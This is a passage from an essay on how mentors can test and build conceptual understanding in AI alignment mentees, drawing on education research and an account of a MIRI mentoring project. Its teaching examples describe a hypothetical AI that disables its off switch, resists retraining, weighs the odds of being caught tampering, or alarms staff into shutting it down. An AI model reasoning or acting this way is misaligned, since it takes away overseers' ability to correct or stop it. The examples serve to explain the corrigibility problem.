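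The mentee might only have learned to repeat a new phrase, "it depends how far ahead the goal extends". As with the spring-loaded bottle lid, the mentor can check by changing the case. Suppose the engineers had trained the robot with a single reward at the end of each week and wanted to retrain it on a Wednesday. A mentee who has followed the argument will see that this training could more easily produce a goal that covers Thursday's parcels, which would give the robot a reason to avoid the depot on Wednesday night.

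### The cost in confidence

Questions like these can lower a mentee's confidence even when it was justified. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and then rate all six again. In one experiment, the average rating of the explained device fell from 3.47 to 3.11. Ratings of the other five, which people hadn't been asked to explain, fell from 3.47 to 3.03. In a control group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device, ratings fell from 3.56 to 3.37. About half of the drop therefore seems to come from something other than explaining, perhaps from answering the same question twice.

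In another experiment, the topics also included how snow forms and how trade with China affects Americans. As before, trying to explain one topic lowered people's ratings of the others.

Some of this lost confidence was probably undeserved. But feeling less sure of everything doesn't help a mentee find the gap in their understanding. Someone who fails to explain "optimizer" may start to doubt the decision theory they learned properly. Groups of researchers might react the same way, and a few failed definitions could then make "we are confused about agency" seem truer than it is. This is speculation, but it would fit Wyeth's complaint about the slogan.

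A mentor can limit the damage by saying which parts of the mentee's statement held up. The mentee with the parcel robot was right that a planner can have a reason to resist retraining, and only left out the conditions. It also helps to agree on how much detail is enough. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, notes that scientific explanations are always incomplete, so a gap isn't by itself a sign of illusion. The mentee can see why the planner might avoid the depot without knowing how a neural network stores a map, but they need to know whether the planner's goal extends past tonight, because the conclusion depends on it. Heck recommends formal models for uncovering illusions, and writing the robot as a short program would force the mentee to decide this.

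The mentee still has to learn whatever was missing. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked some of their students to compare each device with similar ones before explaining it, expecting deeper explanations. The explanations stayed shallow, and these students' ratings fell further than the others'. If a mentor only exposes the gap, the mentee may likewise end up less confident without knowing any more.

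## Explaining an argument to a newcomer as a test

A mentee can't always get a mentor to ask the right questions, but can usually find someone outside the field who will listen to an explanation. Teachers recommend explaining because it may improve the explainer's understanding and because it may show how good that understanding is. Psychologists have tested the first effect in dozens of experiments but have studied the second much less.

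### Explaining to yourself

In 1989, the psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. According to *Understanding Tutor Learning* (Roscoe and Chi, 2007), successful learners in such studies check whether they understand each step, connect it to a principle and anticipate what comes next. Less successful learners mostly repeat or paraphrase the text.

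This doesn't show that explaining helps, since stronger students may just explain more. In 1994, Chi and colleagues therefore asked 14 eighth-grade students to explain each line of a passage on the circulatory system to themselves, while ten others read the passage twice. The group that explained the passage improved more.

Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 69 such comparisons in 2018 and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists their results by type of prompt. The benefit was 0.87 for prompts to spell out a concept, 0.42 for prompts to give a justification, and 0.19 for prompts to reflect on one's own understanding, though only three comparisons used the last type. "What does 'goal' mean here?" may therefore be a better question for a mentee than "How well do you understand this?"

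The benefit may not last, however. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains on tests taken right afterwards, but much more limited evidence of gains after a delay or in ordinary classrooms.

### Preparing to teach and actually teaching

Someone who explains an idea usually prepares first, and the preparation might account for the whole benefit. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning by Teaching and Teaching Expectancy* (Fiorella, 2013) separated the effects of preparing and explaining in four experiments. Students read a lesson on the Doppler effect, which makes a siren's pitch drop as it passes you. Some expected a test and others expected to teach, and some of the students then recorded a video lecture.

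On an immediate test, students who had prepared to teach beat those who had prepared for a test by 0.59 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.55 in another, and actually giving a lecture added nothing to this benefit. A week later, the benefit of preparation alone had disappeared, but students who had given the lecture beat those who had only prepared to teach by 0.79 and 0.90 standard deviations.

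*Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching*, Keiichi Kobayashi's 2019 meta-analysis of 28 such studies, found an average effect size of 0.35 for preparing to teach and 0.56 for preparing and then teaching. In a later analysis of 39 studies, Kobayashi (2024) found that teaching helped students who had expected to teach (0.48) but not those who hadn't (−0.02). The exercise is therefore more likely to help if the mentor announces it in advance.

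A live listener may help too. Kobayashi (2019), in *Interactivity*, estimates a benefit of 0.84 for teaching someone face to face and 0.48 for recording a video or writing an explanation. But only four groups taught face to face, and the two figures mostly come from different studies.

Part of the benefit of explaining may come from recalling the material. *The Retrieval Practice Hypothesis in Research on Learning by Teaching* (Kobayashi, 2022) describes an experiment in which students who lectured without notes did about as well as students who only recalled the text. Both groups did better than students who read a prepared script aloud. Later studies conflict on whether explaining is better than recalling, but a mentee loses nothing by explaining without notes.

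These experiments tested people on ideas that others had already made clear, and no participant had to discover a flaw in an accepted argument.

### Reciting what you already know

Students who tutor other students learn from it, but the gain averages only about 0.35 standard deviations. Roscoe and Chi think the gain is small because tutors mostly recite what they know, which they call "knowledge-telling". In "knowledge-building", by contrast, tutors check their own understanding, draw new inferences and repair mistakes. Training helps, but many tutors still do more telling than building. In one programme, seventh-graders learned to ask each other questions that required inferences, but many went back to reciting when the researchers took away their prompt cards.

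A listener's questions can interrupt someone who is only reciting. Roscoe and Chi (2004), in *The Influence of the Tutee in Learning by Peer Tutoring*, had 17 students study a text about the eye without telling them that they would have to teach it. Seven then taught another student in person, and ten recorded a lesson on video. Those who taught in person later defined more terms correctly. They also stopped to sort out their own misunderstandings about four times per session, while those on video hardly ever did.

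One tutor explained, as the text did, that the eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, because there are no receptors there. The listener asked how this affects vision, which the text didn't cover. The tutor worked out that you don't see anything whose image lands on that spot, and compared it to the area a driver can't see in the mirror.

Across the seven live sessions, listeners asked 240 questions about the material. When a question involved an inference, the tutor's answer went beyond the text 41% of the time, compared with 14% for other questions. The researchers didn't control who asked what, so good explanations may also have prompted good questions. But Roscoe found a similar pattern in a later study of 60 undergraduates, *Self-monitoring and knowledge-building in learning by teaching* (2014). *Learning by Teaching* (Fiorella, 2023) reports that tutors in that study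 did more knowledge-building when their listeners asked more conceptual questions, though listeners rarely ask such questions unprompted.

The 2004 experiment also gives some evidence about explanation as a test. How much a tutor summarized the text was not significantly related to how much the tutor had learned. Tutors who added inferences when they returned to a topic, or who worked through something that confused them, tended to have learned more. With 17 tutors this is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier worry about fluent vocabulary and the illusion of explanatory depth. A mentor should pay most attention to what a mentee adds to the standard account, especially when answering an unexpected question.

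### The picture in the reader's mind

John Wentworth's course for MATS participants included a week of writing that used explanation in both ways. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* describes how each participant chose a mathematical idea slightly beyond their grasp, where they were supposed to know all the words but not yet understand the whole. They had until the third session to study the idea and draft a distillation for newcomers.

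Participants then swapped drafts with a partner, who described what they pictured as they read. The writer compared this with what they had intended. Rohan, the participant who wrote the account, found this useful for spotting things the draft didn't explain properly. Rohan had chosen transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, but spent most of the week learning about them and didn't finish the distillation.

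In *MATS Models*, Wentworth says that writing a distillation and acting as a facilitator depend on the same skill, keeping two people's mental pictures matched. He also has an editor go through a draft and ask for a concrete example before every abstract idea.

A newcomer's description of what they pictured is more informative than a verdict such as "clear" or "confusing", because it can show what they misunderstood. Suppose a mentee writes, "A capable AI will resist shutdown, since it can't achieve its goals once it is off." A newcomer finds this clear, but pictures a robot guarding its plug because it is afraid to die. The mentee meant a system that compares plans and needn't feel anything.

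### A newcomer asks about the off switch

The mentee tries again with an example. A company asks an AI to translate a long manual by Friday. There is a 20% chance that the staff will switch the AI off before then to free up computers, and otherwise it will certainly finish. It therefore has an 80% chance of finishing if it leaves the switch alone and a 100% chance if it disables the switch. A system that always picks the plan most likely to succeed will disable the switch.

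The newcomer still asks, "But why would a program care whether it's on?" The question tests whether the mentee can explain the argument without giving the AI a human motive. The AI in the example picks the plan with the higher number. Staying on raises that number only because a switched-off AI can't translate, so the AI doesn't need any preference for being on.

A newcomer might object, "My satnav picks the best route, and it has never stopped me from turning it off." To answer, the mentee has to explain what "capable" meant in the original sentence. Like the parcel robot whose map showed no engineers, a satnav can't predict that anyone will switch it off. Saying only that the AI is "much smarter" doesn't identify what the satnav lacks.

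The newcomer then suggests giving the AI credit for shutting down. This tests whether the mentee knows how the conclusion depends on the goal. If finishing the manual is worth one point and shutdown is worth less, the AI still does better by disabling the switch. If shutdown is worth more, the AI has a reason to make the staff switch it off, perhaps by alarming them. If both are worth one point, the AI has no preference as long as it is sure to finish. But if the manual proves difficult and the AI has only a 60% chance of finishing, one point for shutdown again gives it a reason to get itself switched off. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) discusses problems of this kind, so the newcomer has reached a research question in about ten minutes.

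A more cautious newcomer might ask whether the staff would notice. Suppose they switch the AI off for good if they catch it tampering. If the chance of getting caught is 30%, an AI that tampers has only a 70% chance of finishing, and it does better to leave the switch alone. Tampering improves its odds only if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. The mentee should now replace "will resist" with "has a reason to resist, which other reasons may outweigh".

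Finally, the newcomer asks how anyone knows that real AI systems choose plans this way. The example can't show this, because it assumes a system that picks the plan most likely to succeed. The mentee should say so and turn to evidence about actual systems. If they repeat the example instead, they have mistaken its assumption for a result.

### How the test misleads

A newcomer can't reliably tell a good argument from a bad one that sounds good. Suppose the mentee had said, "Every intelligent creature we know of tries to survive, so an intelligent machine will too." This is easier to follow than the argument about plans, and many newcomers would accept it. But animals try to survive because natural selection favoured those that did, and nobody has shown that AI training works the same way. An AI might pick up the behaviour from human writing, but that is another argument and needs its own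 evidence.

A correct argument can also fail this test. Anyone who gave Michael Faraday ten minutes to explain electromagnetism would probably have decided that he was confused. Some correct arguments are long, and some listeners are tired or don't know enough probability to follow the example with the manual.

Persuasion is also easy to mistake for explanation. A newcomer may agree because the mentee seems confident or the story is frightening. A newcomer who understands the whole argument but disagrees, perhaps because they expect engineers to find a way to set the credit for shutdown correctly, is better evidence that the explanation worked.

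The most serious problem with using this test for deconfusion is that the newcomer mainly lacks knowledge. Adam Shimi excludes most distillation from deconfusion for this reason, and the participants in Wentworth's writing week were explaining ideas that mathematicians or engineers had already worked out. A mentee can tell a newcomer everything researchers know about shutdown without resolving any of the researchers' own confusions.

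The example with the manual contains one of these. The AI has to consider what would happen if it took an action that it won't take, which is the puzzle from the example of Asher and the cliff. The newcomer is unlikely to ask about it, because "if" causes no trouble in everyday conversation. The mentee and the newcomer can then agree completely while sharing a confusion.

### Setting up the exercise

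The mentor can avoid some of these errors by choosing a listener who is patient, knows no alignment vocabulary and doesn't mind interrupting. It also helps to give listeners a few questions to adapt, since they seldom ask deep ones by themselves. Fiorella suggests asking for a concrete example or asking how an idea would apply in another situation.

The question "Do you understand?" is a poor test, because students' answers to it in recorded tutoring sessions were very misleading. The newcomer should describe how they picture the situation and then predict what happens in a new case. For instance, suppose an identical copy of the AI will take over the translation whenever the staff switch the original off. Does the original still have a reason to disable the switch? According to the argument about plans, it doesn't, because the manual gets finished either way. A newcomer who still pictures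 a frightened robot will probably say that it does. The mentee should watch the newcomer answer. In experiments cited by Kobayashi, tutors understood the material better if they watched their students take a test than if they taught it again.

If the newcomer gets the new case wrong, the mentor can repeat the exercise with two other people. If all three go wrong at the same step, the explanation is probably at fault, but if only one does, the listener may be the problem. To test understanding separately from agreement, the mentor can ask each person what would have to be true for the conclusion to be false, and ignore whether they believe the conclusion.

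An observer who knows the subject should also listen without helping and note any false claim the newcomer accepts. Afterwards, the observer can pick out the words that nobody questioned, such as "if" and "goal", and ask the mentee to explain the argument again without them.

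## How a mentor can tell that a mentee is less confused

A mentor talks to the mentee every week and can look for changes over time, while a newcomer may hear only one explanation. Shimi lists six signs of confusion about a concept, and a mentor can observe three of them directly. Confused people contradict what they said earlier. They change a word's meaning without noticing. When they disagree with someone about the concept, neither person can find a crux, a question whose answer would change one of their minds.

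The mentor has to ask about the other three signs of confusion. A mentee may have too many different intuitions to fit together, or may have intuitions about only a few of the cases the concept should cover. Or the available words may seem to divide up the subject wrongly. A quiet mentee may show none of these signs and still be thoroughly confused.

People may also disagree about whether a finished clarification passes Shimi's two checks, which are that it fits the original intuitions and helps with the application. But they are at least arguing about a fixed definition, which Shimi thinks makes deconfusion easier to falsify than most formal fundamental research.

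However, these checks apply to the clarification, not the mentee. A mentee could take a good definition from the mentor, or learn a lot from a definition that failed. To judge the mentee, the mentor has to watch them handle questions that nobody has clarified for them.

### Seven signs of progress

The following signs come from Shimi's list and the exercises in earlier sections, and nobody seems to have tested them on mentees. Suppose the mentee is studying what it means for a machine to have a goal and often uses a robot vacuum cleaner as an example.

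The easiest sign to look for is that the mentee can give a specific example when asked. Asked for an example of an agent, a mentee might at first say, "Any sufficiently intelligent system," and later, "A vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger from wherever you put it down." A mentee can fake this by memorizing a stock example like the thermostat, so the mentor should also ask for a second example and for something similar that isn't an agent. The mentor may also miss real progress, because some people go blank when they have to answer at once.

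The mentee should also get better at saying what kind of thing a goal is, as the facilitator's question about type signatures in *MATS Models* requires. "There's a goal somewhere inside the machine" might become "By 'goal' I mean a ranking of outcomes, so two machines have the same goal if they rank every pair of outcomes the same way." Anyone who has studied economics can recite this definition, so the mentor can check the mentee's understanding by asking whether the vacuum cleaner ranks outcomes by how clean the floor is or by what its dust sensor reads. A mentor can easily overlook the progress of a mentee who says they are still choosing between two kinds of thing, because this sounds less definite than a recited formula.

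A less confused mentee uses a key word with the same meaning throughout an argument. At first they might say, "We train every AI system to do something, so they all have goals, and anything with a goal will resist interference." Here "goal" first means the purpose of the training, then an outcome the system plans for. Later they might say, "We train every AI system for some purpose, but only a system that plans for an outcome has a reason to resist interference." The mentor can replace "goal" with the mentee's own definition wherever it appears and see whether the argument still works. This exposes a mentee who states a careful definition and then ignores it. But the mentor can miss the same shift if the mentee switches between "aim" and "purpose", and someone who uses a word loosely where the argument doesn't depend on its exact meaning may not be confused.

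As mentees become less confused, they should be able to name a case that would break their own definition. A mentee might start with "A thing has a goal if you can predict it by assuming it wants something, and I can't think of any exceptions" and later say "My definition gives a river a goal, because you can predict its course by assuming it wants to reach the sea." A mentee can fake this by repeating a famous counterexample, such as the bottle cap, so the mentor should ask what the case shows about the definition. Someone with a good definition may not find a counterexample, but should still be able to describe what one would look like.

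Sometimes a mentee makes progress by dropping a question. A mentee who used to say "I still don't know whether language models really have goals" might later say "I've stopped asking that. The answer depended on whether I counted the instructions as part of the model, but I need to know how the model behaves when the instructions change." A mentee can fake this by calling any difficult question "just semantics", so the reason for dropping a question should be specific enough to rule out other questions with the same fault. People rarely mention that they have stopped wondering about something, so a mentor who doesn't keep a dated list of the mentee's questions will probably miss this sign.

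The most convincing sign is that the mentee correctly predicts where a proposal will fail. Suppose someone proposes to infer a machine's goal from its behavior. At first the mentee says, "I'm worried that won't generalize." Later they say, "You'll conclude that the vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor. If you tape over the dust sensor, it'll stop while the floor is still dirty." The second prediction can be tested. Most proposals fail somehow, so the mentee should get credit only for saying where. In one exercise in *MATS Models*, a group lists strategies for alignment, how each one fails, how to patch it, and how the patch fails. The mentor could have the mentee write down the failures privately before the group discusses them. For many proposals, though, nobody will know for years whether the prediction was right.

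Finally, the mentee should be able to say exactly what remains unclear. A mentee who once said "I'm still pretty confused about goals" might now say "I can say what the vacuum cleaner's goal is while its idea of dust stays the same. I don't know what would count as the same goal if it learned that 'dust' was several different things." A mentee could copy such a statement from a list of open problems, so the mentor should ask for the simplest case in which the difficulty arises. Mentors may undervalue these statements, because a mentee who names three gaps can sound more confused than one who names none.

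### Sorting problems by their principles

Researchers have tested some signs of conceptual understanding in physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates grouped the problems by the objects in them, such as blocks on inclined planes, while the doctoral students grouped them by the law needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy. Both groups averaged between eight and nine piles, and the doctoral students took longer, so neither the number of piles nor speed would have identified the experts.

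In a second study, the researchers wrote physics problems that varied the objects and the laws separately. One novice labelled two problems "conservation of energy" because they were worded in terms of energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. A mentee who sees optimization wherever the word appears makes a similar mistake.

A mentor could write short arguments on cards for a mentee to sort, varying the topic and the mistake separately. "Evolution wants us to have children, so it will find a way around contraception" and "The market wants lower prices, so it will find a way around the new tax" both treat a tendency as a plan. "Evolution designed our brains, so it must be more intelligent than we are" makes a different mistake, but a mentee who sorts by topic will put it with the first card. The mentor could also include a card that mentions optimization several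 times but whose only mistake is about probability.

Sorting is an imperfect test. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that surface similarity misled experts too (*The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*). Mason and Singh repeated the task with three classes and reported results that contrast with those of Chi and colleagues, so the difference between novices and experts may not always be so clear (*Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*). A mentee could also learn to recognize mistakes on cards and still make them.

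### A test for physics and part of one for agency

The Force Concept Inventory is a standard multiple-choice test that physics teachers use to measure conceptual understanding. Students can understand the questions before they have taken any physics, so a teacher can give the test before and after a course. The wrong answers come from interviews with students. For example, many beginners think a ball keeps some of the force of the throw after it leaves the hand. A student who guesses will get about 20% of the questions right, and one with consistently mistaken ideas may do worse.

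Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected scores on this test or an earlier version from 62 courses with 6,542 students. He calculated how much of the possible improvement each class achieved, using its average percentage scores:

normalized gain = (final score − starting score) ÷ (100 − starting score)

The 14 traditional courses, which relied mainly on lectures, had an average gain of 0.23. The 48 courses in which students worked through ideas and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48. A class that started at 40% would finish at about 54% in a typical traditional course and 69% in a typical interactive one.

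Hake asked teachers to send him their results, and he acknowledges that this favours outstanding courses because teachers seldom report low gains. The comparison also wasn't randomized. But he cites earlier findings that students learned few of the concepts even from talented and popular lecturers, so mentees may enjoy their meetings without learning much from them. Physicists mostly agree that a low score shows a lack of understanding, but they dispute whether a high score shows that a student has a unified concept of force.

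Nobody seems to have built such a test for agency. It would need agreed answers, which physicists have for forces, but alignment researchers don't agree on whether a thermostat is an agent. Writing realistic wrong answers would also require interviewing many confused mentees and then trying out the questions on many more. Even in subjects with agreed answers, Jones, Bisson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring conceptual understanding in randomised controlled trials*, warn that such tests take a lot of time and money to develop and may not work.

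A partial test is more realistic. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe tests they built for AI models. One has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, and a second expert checked all the answers. The team keeps another 130 questions about decision-theoretic attitudes separate. A mentor's test about agency could likewise score only questions that have a definite answer. It could also ask whether a thermostat is an agent, but only to record the mentee's opinion.

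In some of the scored questions, the mentor could give a definition and ask the mentee to apply it. For example, *Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects. Suppose engineers reverse the wheels of a robot vacuum cleaner, and it keeps sending the wheels the same commands however long it runs. It isn't an agent by this definition, whether or not the definition is a good one. A mentee who says it is an agent because it used to clean the floor well has gone back to the everyday meaning of the word.

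Cooper and colleagues also check whether a model's answers are consistent, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. A mentor could ask a mentee how likely it is that advanced AI systems will resist shutdown, and a few weeks later how likely it is that they will have long-term goals and resist shutdown. The second probability shouldn't be higher than the first. These questions test whether the mentee reasons carefully with concepts they already have, but not whether they can improve a bad one.

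### How mentors misjudge progress

Mentors don't necessarily know how good their mentees are. In *Faculty mentors’, graduate students’, and performance-based assessments of students’ research skill development*, Feldon, Maher and colleagues (2014) compared science, technology, engineering and mathematics graduate students' and their mentors' opinions of the students' research skills with independent scores for the students' research proposals. In most categories, neither the mentors' opinions nor the students' matched the scores more often than chance. When a mentor and a student mentioned the same skill, they disagreed about the student's ability in 44% of cases in the autumn and 75% in the spring. A written proposal doesn't show everything a mentor sees, so the mentors weren't necessarily wrong, but these results are a good reason to look for evidence beyond a mentor's opinion.

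A mentor can check whether a mentee is reasoning better by giving them a flawed argument for a conclusion they both accept and seeing whether the mentee objects. Without a check like this, the mentor may mistake agreement for progress. After three months among people who worry about AI risk, a sceptical mentee may start to worry too without having learned to reason better.

Shared vocabulary is harder to discount, because a mentor who hears a familiar phrase can fill in the rest of the thought. Cooper, Oesterheld and their colleagues had this problem when they rated criticisms of philosophical arguments for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025). A vague criticism sometimes resembled a good one the rater had in mind, which made it hard to decide how much credit to give. Language models also sometimes wrote a correct point followed by text that showed a misunderstanding of it. A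 mentor who thinks they know what comes next should therefore still ask the mentee to continue.

Mentors may also judge mentees by how much they like them. They may let a muddled sentence pass from someone funny and grateful but ask an awkward mentee to explain it. Before each meeting, the mentor can write down one thing the mentee should now be able to do, such as find a counterexample to last week's definition, and afterwards record whether they did it. This won't remove the bias, but a mentor with notes is less likely to remember a conversation as successful just because it was pleasant.

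### Whether other experts would agree

A mentor can ask other experts for their opinion, but experts often disagree about open-ended work. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) explains reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the grant applications, rather than from the reviewers or the circumstances. In the earlier studies it cites, a single reviewer's reliability was between 0.17 and 0.37. At those values, a funder would have to average the scores of 6 to 15 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.75.

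Hesselberg and colleagues studied nearly 135,000 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities ranging from 0.50 to 0.65. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members. For journal articles, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, found an average reliability of 0.34. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers of European grant proposals. But Hesselberg and colleagues point out that high agreement can also mean that reviewers are too alike to notice what the others miss.

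Experts may agree more about single arguments. In one example from Cooper and Oesterheld's team, an argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Another objects that calling all her beliefs true already assumes that people ought to do what she thinks they ought to. These objections sound alike, but all three raters gave the first almost no credit and the second almost full marks. The first premise only reports what Dahlia believes, so it makes no moral claim.

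The team also had four to six people independently rate 52 criticisms and then discuss them for seven or eight hours. Before the discussion, the raters differed from the eventual average by about 0.08 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and afterwards by 0.06 to 0.07. Some raters agreed on how strong a criticism was despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. Large disagreements most often arose because raters had read the text differently or expected different amounts of detail. The raters were a small group who worked on similar questions, so strangers might agree less. Still, these results suggest that outside experts should judge a mentee's arguments rather than conclusions, and should see enough of the conversation to know what the mentee meant.

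### Comparing early and late transcripts

Experts can also compare two pieces of work without scoring either. In *Measuring Conceptual Understanding Using Comparative Judgement*, Bisson, Gilmore and colleagues had 20 students explain what a p-value is. Ten doctoral students in psychology then chose the better answer in each pair they were shown, without a marking scheme. A statistical model turned their choices into a ranking. When the researchers split the judges into two groups of five, the groups' results had an average correlation of 0.75.

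In a second study, 30 mathematicians compared explanations of derivatives, and two halves of the group agreed even more closely (0.87). But their results barely correlated (0.09) with the students' scores on questions from a calculus inventory. Those questions were inconsistent with one another, so the inventory may have been at fault. Even so, judges can agree without measuring what another test measures.

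To find out whether mentees have improved, a mentor could ask someone else to record each mentee discussing an unfamiliar question before the programme, such as whether a company can have a goal. Three months later, the same person would record them discussing another, such as whether an ant colony can make a plan. Half the mentees, chosen at random, should get the questions in the opposite order, in case one is easier. The interviewer should use the same prompts each time, because better prompting could make a mentee look better.

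An assistant then removes names and dates and replaces any terms that the programme taught with plain descriptions. Otherwise the experts who compare the transcripts could recognize the later one by phrases like "type signature" and prefer it for that reason. Several experts who don't know the mentees read each pair in random order and choose the transcript with the clearer reasoning. They should also cite the passages that led to their choice, so that the mentor can tell whether they noticed better arguments or just more confidence.

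If the mentees hadn't improved, the later transcript would win about half the comparisons. With ten mentees, it would win seven or more by luck about one time in six, but nine or more only about one time in a hundred. A mentor with a single mentee would need several questions at each date. To find out whether the mentoring caused the improvement, the mentor would also need transcripts from a control group.

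Comparing transcripts from two dates may not be enough, because skills can develop at different times. Timmerman, Feldon and colleagues (2013), in *Performance-based assessment of graduate student research skills*, scored graduate students' research proposals. The ability to form testable hypotheses seemed to appear early and the ability to draw conclusions from data later. They also discuss a theory that understanding grows in leaps. A mentor who compares transcripts made a month apart might therefore find no change in a mentee who is about to improve a great deal.

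### Ending up less certain

A mentee can become less confused and less certain at the same time. Suppose they start out 90% sure that advanced AI systems will resist shutdown. Three months later, they are 80% sure that training will produce systems that plan, but only 50% sure that such systems would have goals that extend beyond the current task, which gives a 40% chance of both. They may think systems could come to resist shutdown in other ways, but they are much less sure of the conclusion and know which step they doubt most.

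The number of things a mentee finds confusing isn't a good measure either. The essay *confusion isn't going away* argues that thinking doesn't approach a final state without confusion. Answering one question often raises others, as Jeremy Gillen found with his model of an agent.

But a mentee may be less certain only because someone has asked them many difficult questions. The mentor can ask what would change the 50%. A mentee who has thought about it might say, "I'd look at whether systems we reward only for today's task ever give up some of that reward to prepare for tomorrow's." Someone who has only lost confidence may have no idea what to look for.

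## What happened when alignment researchers tried to teach it

The fullest account of an attempt to teach deconfusion comes from a small team that Nate Soares mentored at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023. The mentees gave it in a dialogue that Bird Concept and colleagues published as the project ended. Nobody tested the team's skills before or after, so readers can judge what the team learned only from its members' opinions and output.

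### A year at MIRI

Thomas Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett started the project. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS around January, and Jeremy Gillen in May. At first they tried to describe the "sharp left turn", a feared point at which an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behaviour doesn't. Later they tried to understand how an idealized system would reason about reaching its goals. Every sixth week, Soares talked to them for about four hours a day. The team typically examined a problem, decided it was intractable or not what they wanted, and abandoned it after a few days or months.

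Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with the results. He did learn to think more concretely about cognition, which he says was the main skill Soares was trying to teach, and he felt he understood alignment much better than a year earlier. But the whole field had found more concrete research directions in that time, so he might have learned some of this elsewhere. By March he had decided the project wasn't producing enough concrete problems, and he cut his hours to a quarter.

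He partly blames inexperience. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, but nobody else had done more than a year and a half of research.

Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas from the team, because he thought they might help people build more powerful AI. The team needed his approval to repeat the ideas he did share, and they couldn't easily separate his ideas from their own. Kwa says this discouraged them from showing their work to anyone. When they eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher outside MIRI, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. In the comments, Soares said he had let Hebbar decide what to share, but that the others may not have been told this.

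The team also found it hard to disagree with Soares. According to Kwa, Soares stated surprising claims as if they were obvious and looked distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood. Kwa guessed that Soares could have persuaded him on about a third of their disagreements, but Kwa was afraid to bring them all up, so he missed the chance to find out who was wrong about the ones he didn't raise.

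One misunderstanding lasted for months. Kwa asked which projects outside the main direction Soares would approve of, and they thought of two. One was to build an inspectable program that could solve Winograd schemas, puzzles such as what "it" means in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Kwa worked on the projects on and off without much progress, then learned that Soares had never been excited about them. Soares remembers saying that he didn't see how such work would help, but that Kwa should try it if he felt he could learn something. Soares was trying to teach Kwa to follow his own curiosity, but Kwa seems to have taken his answer as a recommendation.

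The visits took twenty hours every six weeks, an average of more than three hours a week, which is a lot of a senior researcher's time. But a mentee who made such a mistake the day after a visit could continue in the wrong direction for five weeks. The team had a text channel to use between visits but found it less useful than talking. Kwa would have preferred a short weekly meeting, which Soares said would be a greater burden on him.

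### What the rest of the team thought

Gillen says he learned more in those months than at any other time in his life, although he agrees that the project failed to solve any part of alignment. He found Kwa's complaint about concrete problems odd, because turning vague problems into concrete ones was a large part of what they were trying to learn. Kwa replied that people should practice a skill on problems they can solve at least half the time, and that the team had succeeded much less often than that.

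Hebbar was still working on a direction he had started around the end of June, and says it wouldn't exist without Soares. He didn't share Kwa's frustration either. He thinks one person can have a good enough sense of an informal problem to work on it without being able to pass that sense on to anyone else. If so, a mentor with an excellent problem in mind may be unable to give it to a mentee.

Barnett's opinion falls between Kwa's and Gillen's. He says the team often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising, partly because they didn't realize he wanted them to study cognition. He guesses that Soares may have wanted to see whether they would find good directions on their own. Around June 2023 they finally understood what Soares wanted and began to learn more of his specific research methods, but Barnett thought it was too late.

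Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Kwa had gone part-time in March, Gillen arrived in May, and Hebbar's direction began in June. Gillen particularly valued the last few months, when Soares reviewed their research, told them where it was going wrong and taught them to spot similar mistakes. The most favourable reports therefore mostly describe a period when the mentees knew the aim and the mentor criticized their own research. But the mentees had also had more practice by then, and Gillen and Hebbar may suit this kind of research better than Kwa does.

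Barnett also says he can now put on his "Nate-hat" and see why a proposal for aligning AI will break. This would be a good sign of progress if his predictions were right, but a mentee could learn to predict Soares's objections without learning whether they are correct. Barnett himself was stepping back to work out what he believed.

Soares, who said he had only skimmed the dialogue, thought it left out how the project began. Hebbar had asked him to mentor a group of friends. Soares was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much personal attention, so they agreed that he would give it occasionally, and they gave the project what he calls a "sad/grudging shot". He thinks much of what went badly looks like a string of unforced errors only if you don't know this. The year is therefore weak evidence about what the team could have learned from a mentor who had more time for them.

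### Whether deconfusion was worth learning

Kwa came to doubt that early-stage deconfusion deserves much investment, even if people can get better at it. He gave the example of John von Neumann, who worked out from first principles in the 1940s and 1950s that living things must pass on hereditary information in digital form, but got no further. Researchers needed X-ray data to find the structure of DNA. Kwa suspected that AI researchers would likewise learn more from looking inside neural networks than from thinking about agency.

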